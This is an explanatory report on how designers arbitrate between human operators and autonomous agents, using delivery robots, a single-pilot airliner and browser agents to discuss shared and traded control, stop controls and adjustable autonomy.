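# Arbitration between human and autonomous control, and the separation of the technical system from the agent

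## What arbitration is and when it is needed

Arbitration is the process or rule that decides whose commands take effect, and to what extent, when a person and an autonomous agent can both operate the same machine or software. An agent here is decision-making software that pursues a goal by operating something, such as a program that steers a car, flies an aircraft, moves a robot arm or fills in forms on a website. Many agents now do most of a job well and the rest badly, so designers keep a person within reach of the controls, which makes arbitration necessary.

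The Korean company Woowa Brothers has run delivery robots around one of its grocery stores in the Gangnam district of Seoul since February 2025. The fleet has grown from four robots to more than 20, which cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention, according to Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*. They travel more than 7,000 kilometres a month on their own, so a person has to step in for roughly another 56 kilometres. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, describes the usual arrangement in the industry. Each robot sends its status to a remote operations centre, and when it gets stuck, an operator can take over and drive it using its cameras. One operator in Seoul now watches more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start.

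Measuring autonomy by distance makes a robot look more independent than it is, because trouble tends to cluster at crossings, roadworks and sudden obstacles. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026), a paper on sidewalk navigation, therefore reports both the share of the distance driven under human takeover and the number of interventions for the distance travelled. If a robot needs a person for two metres at each of fifty crossings over a ten-kilometre day, it is 99 percent autonomous by distance, but control passes to a person and back fifty times.

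Suppose one such robot has an agent on board and a radio link to an operator, and a van blocks the pavement. The agent commands the wheels to stop, while the operator, who can see a gap, pushes the joystick to go round on the left. Both commands reach the same motors, which can turn at only one speed at a time, so something has to determine that speed. If the designer writes no rule, the wheels follow whichever message arrived last, and if both sources keep sending, the robot jerks between stopping and going. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues of robots that people and software operate together, lists an "arbitration law" among the things a designer must typically specify, along with the form of the human input and the robot's own autonomy.

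Arbitration is needed when the operator and the agent can both act on the same thing and their commands can differ. This is true even if they never act at the same time, because something must still decide whose turn it is. If the operator could only watch, or the agent could only sound a warning, the vehicle's wheels would receive commands from only one source and there would be nothing to arbitrate.

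### Control, authority and responsibility

Designers need a more precise definition of "control" than everyday usage provides. In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) define it through the weaker notion of influence. A party has control when it influences a situation strongly enough that the situation develops towards, or stays within, what that party prefers. In their example, a person carrying a small table across a room controls the table's movement. When a second person takes the other end, both bear the load and affect where the table goes, so they share control.

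Suppose a small wagon replaces the second person. It assists by carrying weight, but nobody would say that it controls anything. If the wagon has sensors and steers away from obstacles, it also acts to bring about one outcome rather than another, and Flemisch and colleagues would say that human and machine share control. So a helper begins to share control when, besides bearing part of the effort, it responds to its surroundings in a way that affects the outcome.

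A third person who only calls out "turn around" or "you first" might also share control in a broad sense, if the carriers always do as she says. Engineers mostly keep the term for a direct, physical hold on the movement, and Flemisch and colleagues ask anyone who extends it to spoken guidance to say so. That seems sensible, because otherwise anyone who gives advice would count as sharing control.

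Influence and control differ in degree. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) say that influence becomes control above a threshold. They add that a controlling party needs some ability to perceive and act, and enough independence that other forces don't overwhelm its efforts. Pedestrians' interactions with robots can be borderline. Rojas mentions a study of online videos in which seven passers-by pushed a stuck delivery robot, and one of them walked on beside it, arms around it, once it moved again. The pushes were influence, but walking with arms around the robot is harder to classify, because that depends on whether the robot would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

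Authority is permission to control something or to decide who controls it. It ought to be in place before anyone exercises control, but someone can easily have one without the other. An operator whose video feed has frozen keeps full authority over the robot but has almost no control of it, while a pedestrian who shoves it off the kerb controls it briefly without any authority. An arbitration rule determines both who may command the robot's wheels and whose command reaches them.

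Responsibility means having a duty to see that something goes well and being answerable if it doesn't. After a delivery robot in Los Angeles repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter, its maker, Serve Robotics, said nobody had been driving it remotely. According to Rojas, the company blamed a safety system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way. A company can honestly say this only if it knows which source of commands the robot was following at the time, which is a practical reason to make the arbitration rule explicit and log what it does.

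A person can be responsible for an outcome they could not control when it happened. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues discuss a drunk driver who, at the moment of the crash, can neither perceive the road properly nor avoid the accident. We still blame the driver for choosing to drink before driving. By the same reasoning, a manager who gives one operator more robots than anyone could watch may be responsible for a collision the operator could not prevent. An operator who is held responsible for the robot's conduct but is not permitted to stop it has a legitimate complaint against whoever designed the scheme.

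### Supervisory, traded and shared control

The vocabulary for dividing control between people and machines is decades older than delivery robots and comes from work in places where people could not safely go. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* dates modern teleoperation to around 1945, when Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, built mechanical linkages that let an operator handle radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. Electrical drives and closed-circuit television later let operators work from any distance, but over long distances the pictures arrived late. By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown that this delay made machines hard to steer, and the same problem then occurred on a real mission with the lunar lander Surveyor. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed that the person send goals and a computer at the far end handle the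 quick reactions. Hagenow and colleagues trace the term "shared control" to work on space robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. They trace its near-synonym "shared autonomy" to projects such as ROTEX, a German space robot of the early 1990s that used its own sensors to close the fine control loops in tasks like turning a shaft.

Most later writers take their distinction between shared and traded control from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) report on underwater machines, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A human and a computer share control when they are "working on the same task at the same time" (quoted in de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*). They trade control when they work on the same task at different times.

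In a traded scheme, arbitration determines when control passes between the operator and the agent. When the operator of the robot behind the van takes the joystick, the agent's commands stop reaching the wheels until the agent regains control. In a shared scheme, arbitration determines how much each one's commands count at every instant. The operator's push to the left and the agent's tendency to keep clear of the kerb both affect the path that the robot follows.

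De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists say "shared control" for any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and a person matters. They prefer a stricter definition from a 2018 paper by Abbink and others, in which human and machine act together, in one continuous loop of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. This definition excludes warning systems, since the person still makes the decision and carries it out. It also excludes the computer that stabilises a fighter aircraft too unstable for any pilot to fly unaided, because the pilot and computer work at the same time but on different tasks. By this definition, the low-level electronics that hold the delivery robot's wheels at the requested speed do not share control with anyone.

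A single vehicle can combine shared and traded control. De Winter and colleagues describe a driver who feels guiding forces from the automation through the steering wheel while adaptive cruise control manages the speed, so the steering is shared and the speed is traded. If an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the foot replaces the cruise control, both are shared. The mixture can also change during a drive. In H-Mode, a scheme modelled on a rider and a horse, Flemisch and colleagues put the human's share of control at about 80 percent under "tight rein" and about 20 percent under "loose rein", and a further mode gives the machine full control. Control is shared in both rein modes, and the human and the machine trade shares when the mode changes.

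In supervisory control, a person sets goals and watches while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. The operator in Seoul normally works this way, since one person could not steer twenty robots at once. *Attune* (2026), a study of operators' attention, points out that robot operators' work ranges from driving directly to monitoring with hardly any intervention. The same person may do both within a minute. Writers disagree on how supervisory control relates to shared and traded control. Flemisch and colleagues treat it as a special form of traded control, while Hagenow and colleagues report that the early literature treated shared and traded control as subsets of supervisory control. The disagreement matters little to a designer. It matters more that a supervisor who may step in is a second source of commands, even on a day when she never touches the joystick.

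### Three layers at which control can divide

An operator can also change what the robot does without steering it, by typing in a new address. Flemisch and colleagues distinguish three layers of control, which differ mainly in how urgent the decisions are.

| Layer | What a command settles | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The destination and the route | Which customer's door, by which streets |
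| Tactical | The next manoeuvre | Cross now or wait; pass the van on the left |
| Operational | The movement itself | Speed and heading of the wheels |

The people moving the table fit the same scheme. The two carriers work at the operational layer, and the person calling out directions works at the tactical one. If all three agreed beforehand to take the table to a bus, they made that decision at the strategic layer. Flemisch and colleagues add a layer that spans the other layers, for communication about the cooperation itself. "I'll take it from here" belongs to this layer, as would a robot's request for help.

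Authors name the layers differently. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) uses four layers and puts steering in the lowest, "execution". It uses "operational" for tasks such as keeping a set distance from the car in front. In this report, steering counts as operational.

A person can control one layer while the agent controls another. At a busy crossing, the operator might watch the traffic through the cameras and press a "cross now" button while the agent does all the steering. This is often better than using a joystick because, as early space engineers found, half a second of delay can ruin steering but does much less harm to a decision like which side of a van to pass. Conversely, an operator may steer the robot by hand for ten metres without changing the address or route the software set.

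Each layer can also have its own scheme. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of control that is shared at the operational layer, both shared and traded at the tactical layer, and traded at the strategic layer. Who controls the robot can therefore depend on the layer, and an arbitration rule that covers only the wheels is incomplete. Suppose the agent had planned to pass the van on the right, but the operator steers left and then lets go of the joystick. She steered at the operational layer, but she probably meant to make a tactical choice. The rule has to specify whether the agent should treat it as one and carry on to the left, or return to its old plan.

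### Why a level of automation does not settle who prevails

Systems of this kind are often described by their level of automation. Sheridan and Verplank introduced the idea in 1978, and Hornbæk and colleagues print a later version with ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a narrowed set at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 up it acts by itself. It informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

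The scale summarizes how a decision normally comes about, but it mostly leaves open what happens when two commands conflict. Two delivery robots might both cross roads at level 7, acting first and informing the operator afterwards. If the operator pulls the joystick back halfway through a crossing, one robot might stop at once, while the other finishes crossing because its designers thought that a robot standing in the road was the greater danger. The operator's command prevails in the first case and the robot's in the second, even though both robots operate at the same level.

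Real systems show the same gap. Hornbæk and colleagues place an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground anywhere from level 5 to level 8, depending on how much time it gives the pilot and when it informs the pilot. At every one of these levels, the system can take control if the pilot fails to act, which is what matters for arbitration. Automatic emergency braking in cars is an even clearer case. De Winter and colleagues cite it as automation that can switch itself on and override the human when time is short. It overrides the driver for a second or so, in a car that the driver may otherwise steer, accelerate and brake entirely manually.

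## Separating the technical system from the agent

Levels of automation do not settle whether the human or the automation prevails, partly because they treat "the automation" as one thing. In everyday speech, "the robot" means both the wheeled box on the pavement and the software that decides where it goes. A designer writing an arbitration rule has to separate the two, because the operator and the software compete for control of the box, which only carries out the commands it receives. *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas* (2024), a formal account of human-robot teams, makes the same separation. The person and the agent each observe the technical system and its surroundings and assess what the other can do. They negotiate the division of control on that basis.

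### The work-system model

Schulte, Donath and Lange published a notation for drawing the system boundary in 2016. Schulte and Donath (2019), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, restated it as a design procedure, mainly for crewed and uncrewed military vehicles. Ordinary systems engineering draws the boundary around the technical functions and leaves the operator outside, as their user. That works while the automation does small, fixed jobs. Schulte, Donath and Lange want the operator inside the boundary too once software perceives, plans and decides, and the division of labour shifts during the work.

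The designer starts with the purpose of the work, leaving the machinery for later, and first describes a work process as a closed box. The work objective, the mission or reason for the work, usually comes from outside as an order. Information, supplies and the physical surroundings are also inputs, and the process acts on a work object. For an airline flight, the objective comes from the airline's dispatchers and the work object is the passengers. Air traffic control is a neighbouring process that exchanges requests and clearances with the flight but doesn't set its objective. For the delivery robot, the objective might be "take this order to the customer's door", and the work object is the bag of groceries.

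The designer looks inside the work system only after that. It contains two roles, the worker and the tools. The worker knows and understands the objective, pursues it on its own initiative and breaks it down into tasks. The tools perform those tasks only when the worker tells them to. By definition, at least one human must be in the worker's role. Machines on their own have no purpose in this model, so however capable they are, they are a technical artefact and not a work system.

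The model then adds a cognitive agent, software with some ability to perceive, plan and decide, which can fill either role. A delegated agent is one of the tools. It takes tasks from the person and uses other tools to carry them out, as when one operator directs several unmanned aircraft, each with its own agent on board. An associate agent works alongside the person. It acts towards the objective without waiting for a task, for instance by drawing a pilot's attention to a warning she has missed.

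Delegation lets one person run more machines, but putting complex automation under one person also produces errors. Schulte and his co-authors wanted an associate to counteract these errors by steering the person's attention or taking on work when the person has too much. To do this, the associate must estimate the person's state of mind. The same person can have both a delegated agent that waits for an address and then drives a delivery robot there, and an associate that detects when she has overlooked a robot stuck on a crossing and alerts her. The associate may be much simpler software than the delegated agent.

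Two kinds of relation connect the parts. In a hierarchical relation, one party gives tasks and the other performs them. The relation between worker and tools is always hierarchical. In a cooperative relation (the original term is "heterarchical"), neither party is subordinate to the other, as with the human and an associate. The notation does not allow a tool or an agent to be placed above a human. It also excludes cooperation between a person and a delegated agent, since a delegated agent is a tool by definition.

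Cooperation here stops short of equality. The associate may neither set the work objective nor question it, and the human always has the final decision. The engineers define autonomy as the authority to set one's own objective, and they reserve it to humans "for ethical and other reasons", without much further argument. One practical reason is easy to supply. People judge whether the system did its job by comparing the result with the objective, and an agent that could rewrite the objective could turn any result into a success. (Whether a ban on questioning it also makes a good rule for conflicts is a separate matter.)

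### The model on an airliner with one pilot

In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, Shively, Brandt and colleagues tried the notation on NASA's concept for an airliner with a single pilot on board. Cockpit automation and a dispatcher on the ground, who also has automation, take over much of the second pilot's work. Their first case is a fuel leak on a flight between San Francisco and Boston.

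The cockpit automation detects a fuel imbalance and alerts the pilot and the dispatcher. The researchers drew it as a tool, since a simple sensor could do this. The pilot then asks for a diagnosis, and the automation reports a leak in the left tank. That takes some intelligence, so they redrew it as an agent. The pilot tells the agent to manage the fuel, and it opens a cross-feed valve and switches off the pumps on the right so that the aircraft draws on the leaking tank. Meanwhile, the dispatcher has a second agent plan a diversion to another airport. She and the pilot agree on the plan as equals, the onboard agent arranges it with air traffic control, and the pilot tells the agent to go ahead.

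A second case, a thunderstorm on the way to Chicago, fitted almost the same diagram. But Shively and colleagues admit that they spent considerable time debating which piece of automation was an agent and which was a tool. They eventually borrowed rating scales from other fields, including one for airline crews' decision-making skills. The cockpit automation had changed category between the first step and the second because of what the pilot asked it to do, so inspecting the hardware would not have settled the question.

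In Shively and colleagues' third, more difficult case, a pilot on the final approach to Washington disconnects the autopilot and turns towards the White House, less than thirty seconds away. The agent warns the pilot, locks the pilot out of the controls and corrects the course, but the dispatcher can still hand control back. Here an agent supervises a human, which the original model does not allow. The diagram shows this only as a different type of link between two symbols. Shively and colleagues conclude that the notation lacks an explicit element for authority. This is a serious gap for arbitration, because arbitration rules determine who has authority.

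### What an act of delegation can contain

A single arrow from worker to tools also doesn't show how much delegations can differ. Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, has proposed several ways to mark the arrow. They are based on a trade-off he described with Parasuraman. For a given standard of performance, handing over more work to the system leaves a person with less to do but makes the system harder to predict. Better design can reduce both workload and unpredictability somewhat, but the designer must still choose a balance between them.

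| What varies | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Method: goals, plans, constraints or general priorities | "Reach this door"; "take these three streets"; "keep off the cycle lane"; "better late than spilled" |
| Separation in time and distance | The operator instructs it from the next room now, or from another city the night before |
| Span of the task | One crossing, or a whole day's deliveries |
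| Autonomy within the task | It crosses roads by itself, or asks first |
| Stage of the work | It only reports what it sees, or it also decides and acts |
| Connectivity | It halts when the radio link fails, or continues on its earlier orders |

Miller illustrates these with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for the two-person crew of an attack helicopter. When the helicopter met an enemy, the software found nearby places to hide and displayed them. Its autonomy in this task was very high because the crew could not interrupt the calculation, but little could go wrong because the task was narrow and the pilots still decided where to fly. The software also drafted a report of the encounter for headquarters. Its autonomy in this task was only intermediate, and it usually had to show the draft to a pilot before sending it, though the crew could authorise automatic sending before the mission.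 A single level of autonomy would therefore not describe the whole system.

Miller includes under autonomy the question of whether the supervisor may take over the tools herself or must always work through the agent. This bears directly on arbitration, because the technical system has two possible sources of commands if she can use the tools directly. If she must work through the agent, she cannot bypass it when it misunderstands her.

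### Drawing the boundary

The model and these amendments reduce to a procedure that a designer can carry out on one sheet of paper.

1. List everything that carries out commands. A part belongs here if it would do the same thing whoever sent the command.
2. List everything that chooses commands, people included.
3. Write down who sets the goal, and who may change it once work has begun.
4. Draw the links. Mark whether each one carries a goal, a command or only information, and who has the authority to cut it.

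The second list should be longer than the work-system model suggests. A bumper switch that stops the motors when the robot touches something has no representation of any objective, and Schulte and his co-authors would count it as a tool. But it acts on the same motors that the agent and the operator control, so an arbitration rule must cover it. Automatic emergency braking in cars belongs on the list for the same reason.

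When it is unclear who does the choosing, it helps to divide the work into stages. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) uses seven: set a goal, form an intention, plan the action, execute it, perceive the result, interpret it, and compare it with the goal. A semi-autonomous agent carries out the last five. A "filter" agent only perceives the result, interprets it and compares it with the goal, so it sends no commands and needs no arbitration, although it can still mislead the person who does send them. Teams that already model their products in the Systems Modeling Language, a standard engineering notation, can use a more formal method, an extension of the language for teams of people and AI agents, which Miller and Todd (2026) describe in *Applying a Systems Modeling Language Extension to Human–AI Team Design*.

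On the delivery robot, the motors, the brakes, the lid lock and the electronics that hold the requested wheel speed carry out commands. The navigation software, the remote operator and the bumper switch determine these commands. The shop sets the goal when it accepts an order. The boundary between the technical system and the agent separates functions, and one reason people overlook it is that the navigation software and the wheel-speed electronics may well share a circuit board. A designer who wants to be able to disconnect the agent alone has to make sure the hardware allows it.

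An AI model that works in a user's browser is harder to separate into parts, because none of them are visible. Suppose somebody asks one to book a train ticket. The model only produces text, such as an instruction to click a certain button. Surrounding software sends the model a picture of the page, reads the reply, performs the click and sends the next picture. The browser and the railway's website are the tools. The website accepts the booking because it comes from the user's account, which is already logged in.

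| | Delivery robot | AI model in a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out commands | Motors, brakes, lid lock, wheel-speed electronics | Browser, website |
| Chooses commands | Navigation software, operator, bumper switch | Model and the software that runs it, user |
| Sets the goal | The shop | The user |
| Gives the commands their authority | The company's permission to operate | The user's account |

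The model and the surrounding software together make up the agent, because they pursue a goal by operating something, with the model choosing what to click and the software carrying out the click. The user's account is separate from both the agent and the machine. It carries the authority to act, and an agent in a logged-in browser has all of that authority, even if the surrounding software then enforces narrower permissions. The railway treats the agent's clicks and the user's as coming from the same customer. If the agent had its own account, the user could cancel that account without locking herself out.

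### Four different controls

Separating the agent from the machine in the drawing shows that "stop" and "take over" are both ambiguous. A person may want any of four things, and each affects a different part of the drawing.

| Control | Delivery robot | AI model in a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Navigation software sends no more commands | Surrounding software asks the model for no more steps |
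| Stop the machine | Brakes hold the wheels, whatever anyone commands | The website or browser accepts no more actions from the account |
| Redirect the agent | "Go round by the park" | "Take the later train" |
| Operate the machine directly | Operator steers with the joystick | User clicks on the page herself |

A designer who provides a button for stopping only the agent or only the machine has to guess which one people will want to stop. Consider an operator who sees the robot drift towards the kerb at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. She wants to stop the robot, so she presses a button marked "disconnect autonomy", but this only stops the navigation software from sending commands. The wheel-speed electronics were built to hold the last speed requested, so the robot keeps moving. She needs two seconds to get hold of the joystick, and her first command takes another quarter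 of a second to arrive. In that time the robot travels about 3.4 metres with nobody driving it, even though every component has worked as specified.

One remedy is a timer in the wheel-speed electronics that applies the brakes when no new command has arrived for, say, a fifth of a second. The robot would travel 0.3 metres before the timer ran out and, with moderate braking, another 0.75 metres before it stopped. Stopping is a good response on a pavement but may be a bad one halfway across a road. The designer therefore has to decide what the robot should do when nobody is driving it, and build that response into the technical system, because by then there is no agent to choose one. Another remedy is to activate the joystick before disconnecting the agent.

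The opposite mistake is to stop the machine and leave the agent running. The navigation software may continue to command forward motion while the brakes are on, and the robot will lurch forward as soon as someone releases them. The software may also classify the wheels as stuck and plan a way to free them. Somebody untangling a shopping bag from the axle needs both the machine and the agent stopped.

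Stopping an agent or a machine only affects what has not yet happened. If the user presses "stop" just after a software agent has clicked "pay", the agent halts, but the railway continues to process the order. To undo it, she must cancel the ticket on the website herself. Writing for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Cohoon (2026) traces the stop button for AI agents to a usability rule more than 35 years old, that software should have clearly marked exits. Under the same principle, software should also make actions easy to undo, and Cohoon gives version control for code as an example.

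A stop button should also not depend on the agent it is meant to stop. If the button only sends the agent a request to halt, a frozen or confused agent may never act on it. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) puts human oversight into a component separate from the agent. It specifies when a person steps in, which person, in what form and over which channel, and proposes making these settings part of the protocols agents use to communicate, so that they don't have to be rebuilt for each application.

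Some systems are hard to separate in this way. *Human-artificial interaction in the age of agentic AI* (2025) contrasts multi-agent systems, in which people and programs keep clear boundaries, with what it calls Centaurian systems, in which human and machine contributions merge into one decision. If a doctor and a program have revised a diagnosis together twenty times, nobody can remove the program's part and leave the doctor's. The paper proposes keeping the communication between human and machine observable and the transitions explicit, so that someone can later trace how the decision was made. This helps with accountability, but it doesn't let the doctor remove the program's influence on a judgement she has already formed.

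### Tool or counterpart

So far this report has described the agent as a party that a person can instruct, stop or compete with. Some researchers object to this way of talking. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, has been arguing about it since 1997, when he held a series of public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes was promoting software agents that take the initiative using information about a user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that people understand and control.

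In his 2021 essay *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman says that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do, because they are responsible, not the machines. In lecture slides, he also says that only humans are liable. In the essay, he expects successful products to be "supertools" and active appliances, not teammates. He does not want less automation, and he rejects the assumption that more of it must mean less human control. He cites digital cameras, which contain a good deal of AI and still let users take the pictures they want. To deal with failures, he would install the equivalent of a flight recorder in every robot.

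Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, think this view overlooks how people experience such systems. A typewriter affects how an author writes, but she never feels that it is writing her book. If an autonomous typewriter produced the text and she edited it, she would be doing a different job and might not feel responsible for the result. They cite a study in which even adaptive cruise control made drivers experience the car as something other than themselves. The drivers found it supportive, but driving meant less to them. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl also cite Maes's reply that she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for doing so. She wants someone else to do the repair, and no improvement to a tool would give her that.

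They do not conclude that machines should behave like people. A humanlike manner raises expectations that the system cannot fulfil, and people may feel they have lost autonomy when they hand work to something that seems human. They prefer the name "otherware" for a counterpart that is plainly not human. Advocates of human-autonomy teaming go further, and according to *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022), a person and an autonomous agent form a team only if the person perceives and accepts the agent as a full member.

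Some positions fall in between. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) uses military dog handlers as its model. The paper argues that AI systems are not agents, but that their handlers should view them as agents because the handlers will then treat the systems with care, while it remains clear that the handlers are in charge and responsible. In an exchange that Shneiderman (2026) reports in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, the information scientist Chirag Shah agrees that AI is by nature just a tool. But he argues that AI systems, unlike hammers, change what their users believe they know, precisely because people deploy these systems as if they had agency.

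Much of the dispute is about responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants judged a morally serious mistake by a two-member team, with no good reason to blame one member over the other. Participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined themselves in the team. These studies do not support the fear that people will use a machine teammate to avoid responsibility, though judging an invented case is easier than answering for a real one.

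Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about their use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The interviewees readily accepted a model when it made suggestions and a person decided. They hesitated when it began to seem like a collaborator, because nobody could then say who owned the outcome, although several liked a collaborator for brainstorming. When teams could not make a model's role clear, they often decided not to use it, even if they expected it to help. Sometimes they made it more of a tool by narrowing its task or adding a review step. One engineer said the breakthrough came from making the model's role clearer, not from making the model better.

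### One artefact, several roles

If the role can change while the software stays the same, there may be no fixed answer to whether a given machine is a tool or a counterpart. *Shift and Blend* (Rozendaal, van Beek and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea into a tool-agent spectrum, which classifies objects by whether they seem to have intentions of their own and whether they serve the user's intentions. An object that does neither is a thing, and one that only serves the user's intentions is a tool. One that seems to have its own intentions but doesn't serve the user's is an agent, and one that does both is a partner.

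Researchers compared guide dogs with BagSight, a leather backpack that shifts on its wearer's back, away from obstacles and towards light. Six visually impaired people and a dog trainer described the dogs. One called his dog an instrument that walks two steps ahead of him. Another's dog knew a garden where it could find bread, and would not come back until it had eaten it. A dog that refuses to cross a dangerous road is a partner, and its disobedience is useful. Sixteen sighted students wore the backpack, blindfolded for some of the time. Some spoke of it as their eyes or as an obstacle detector, others said it wanted to go somewhere, and a few called it a buddy.

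Rozendaal and colleagues describe what changes an object's role. Lifelike movement makes a thing look like an agent, and usefulness makes it a tool. It becomes a partner when its apparent aims come to match the user's, and a partner that fits its user closely enough can become a tool again. A breakdown turns any tool or agent into a mere thing that somebody has to examine. The evidence is thin because it comes from interviews about two unusual cases. But the backpack followed the same simple program throughout, so the differences in how people saw it must have come from the wearers and the situation.

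The spectrum therefore describes how people experience an artefact, while the work-system drawing shows which part sends commands to which. The drawing does not depend on either side of the dispute being right. A designer can list the navigation software among the things that choose commands knowing only that it selects wheel speeds nobody has individually requested, and that it can be disconnected while the wheels still turn. Shneiderman could call the software and the wheels two tools, but he would still need two ways of stopping them, and his flight recorder would be of little use if it could not distinguish the software's commands from the operator's. Even if Sadeghian and Hassenzahl called the software a counterpart, the robot would still roll on for 3.4 metres after somebody disconnected the software.

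The work-system model draws on both views. Shneiderman would dislike that it allows software to work beside a person on its own initiative, but would approve of it reserving the objective and the final decision for the human. Its definition of the worker as someone who understands the objective leans towards the counterpart view. A designer who finds that definition too strong for software can instead define an associate by its observable behaviour: unlike a delegated agent, it acts or makes proposals without being asked.

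How people experience the agent matters more in designing the controls. When the robot hesitates at a crossing, an operator who regards it as a tool will probably reach for the joystick, while one who regards it as a counterpart may send it an instruction and wait. Operators may differ in this as much as the students did, so they need both controls within reach and a display that shows which one they are using.

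## Choosing what can change hands and who may change it

Even with a joystick and an instruction box, an operator needs to know which parts of the robot's work she may take over and whether the robot may hand work to her unasked. Designers usually discuss these questions under the term "adjustable autonomy", which means autonomy whose extent can change during operation. They have to answer them before writing any rule for when control should pass, because the rule can apply only to work that the design allows to change hands.

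### What an agent can do, may do and must do

*Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) separates two everyday meanings of "autonomy": self-sufficiency, which is how well something can take care of itself, and self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside constraint. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues) describes self-sufficiency as descriptive, since an observer can discover it by watching the robot work, and self-directedness as prescriptive, since somebody has to grant it. Both depend on the task and the situation, so a robot may manage well in an office corridor but need constant help on gravel.

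Robotics often does not distinguish the two. According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, the field's predominant definition of autonomy is the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention. The Seoul robots' figure of 99.2 percent measures autonomy in this sense. If the company responded to a complaint by having operators steer every robot across every road, the figure would fall, although the robots would be as capable as before.

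*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) draws on Bradshaw's chapter and related work to name three things a designer can adjust. Capabilities are what the agent can do, and a designer can limit them by restricting its access to information. Permissions are the actions the agent may take by itself, and obligations are the tasks somebody has allocated to it.

A robot's ability to do a task and its permission to do it can change separately. Suppose that on Monday a delivery robot can cross a road near a school, is allowed to cross it alone, and must deliver by nine o'clock. On Tuesday, the operations centre withdraws permission for that crossing between eight and nine. The robot has the same cameras and software and could cross as well as it did on Monday, but it now stops at the kerb and waits for an operator. On Wednesday, the permission is restored, but snow covers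 the kerb. The robot is allowed to cross but can't judge the crossing, and it will probably go ahead unless somebody notices.

On Tuesday, the robot also had conflicting requirements, because it still had to deliver by nine but was no longer allowed to take the only route that would get it there in time. If the designer hasn't said which requirement takes priority, the software will settle the conflict by accident, perhaps by sending the robot on a long detour along a busier road.

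Permission is the most convenient of the three to change, because the change takes a second and is easy to reverse. Improving an ability may take months of engineering, but removing one can be quick and is sometimes safer than forbidding its use. A browser agent that has never received the user's card number cannot type it into the wrong website, even if it misreads its instructions.

### What varies, who varies it, how, why and when

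Methnani and colleagues describe schemes for changing autonomy by five design questions. The table applies them to the school crossing.

| Question | Possible answers | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Which aspect varies? | Permissions, obligations or capabilities | Permission to cross alone |
| Who varies it? | The human, the agent or both | The operator withdraws it; the robot may also ask for help |
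| How? | In steps or continuously | In steps: cross alone, cross after approval, never cross |
| Why? | To prevent a problem or to correct one | To prevent one, before children arrive |
| When? | During design, during operation or at another stage | Each school morning, at eight |

A designer has to specify in some detail which aspect varies. Johnson and colleagues cite the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who distinguished eleven aspects in which an agent may or may not depend on others, including information, interpretation, planning, monitoring and skill. A robot might stop in front of something flapping on the pavement because it can't identify the object. An operator who can tell it "plastic sheet, drive over it" supplies an interpretation. If the designer made only the steering transferable, the operator has to drive the robot over the sheet herself.

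How autonomy changes depends partly on what is being changed. Top speed can fall gradually from walking pace to a crawl as the pavement gets crowded, but permission to cross a road can't sensibly be partial.

Preventive and corrective changes require different information. The operations centre can use a timetable to prevent trouble at the school. Someone can correct the robot after it misjudges a gap in the traffic only if they detect the error in time to act.

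### Who may start a change

In a human-initiated scheme, only the person can start a change. The software needs no list of conditions for giving up control, and the person is never handed control unexpectedly. But she has to notice when a change is needed. Methnani and colleagues point out that she must receive the relevant information to decide, which is hard to arrange when she is monitoring twenty robots and one of them is approaching a flight of steps.

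In an agent-initiated scheme, the operator does not have to watch constantly, because the robot calls when it needs help. However, the designer must program the conditions that trigger a call, and the robot will not call about errors it fails to recognise. For example, if it misclassifies a ramp as a kerb with high confidence, it will carry on without calling.

Frequent requests for help can also leave robots waiting for the operator. Suppose each of twenty robots asks for help twice an hour and each request takes the operator one minute. She is then busy for forty minutes of every hour. If requests arrive at random, about two in three will have to wait, and the average wait will be about a minute. If the designer makes the robots ask half as often, only about one request in three has to wait, but each hour the robots deal alone with twenty situations in which they would previously have asked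 for help.

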